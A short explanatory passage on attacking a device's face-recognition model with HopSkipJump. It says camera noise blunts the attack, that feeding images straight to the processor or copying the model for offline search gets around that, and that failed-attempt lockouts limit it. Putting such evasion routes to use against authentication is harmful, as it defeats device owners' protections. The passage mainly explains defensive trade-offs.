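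The camera makes an attack somewhat harder. An attacker who has to show printed pictures to the lens cannot control each pixel exactly, so the tiny changes HopSkipJump uses to probe the model would be too small to survive the noise. Someone who can feed images directly to the processor avoids that problem. The device can also limit failed attempts. A phone that demands a passcode after five failed face scans stops a search that needs hundreds of rejected images, unless the attacker can copy the model and run the search on another computer.
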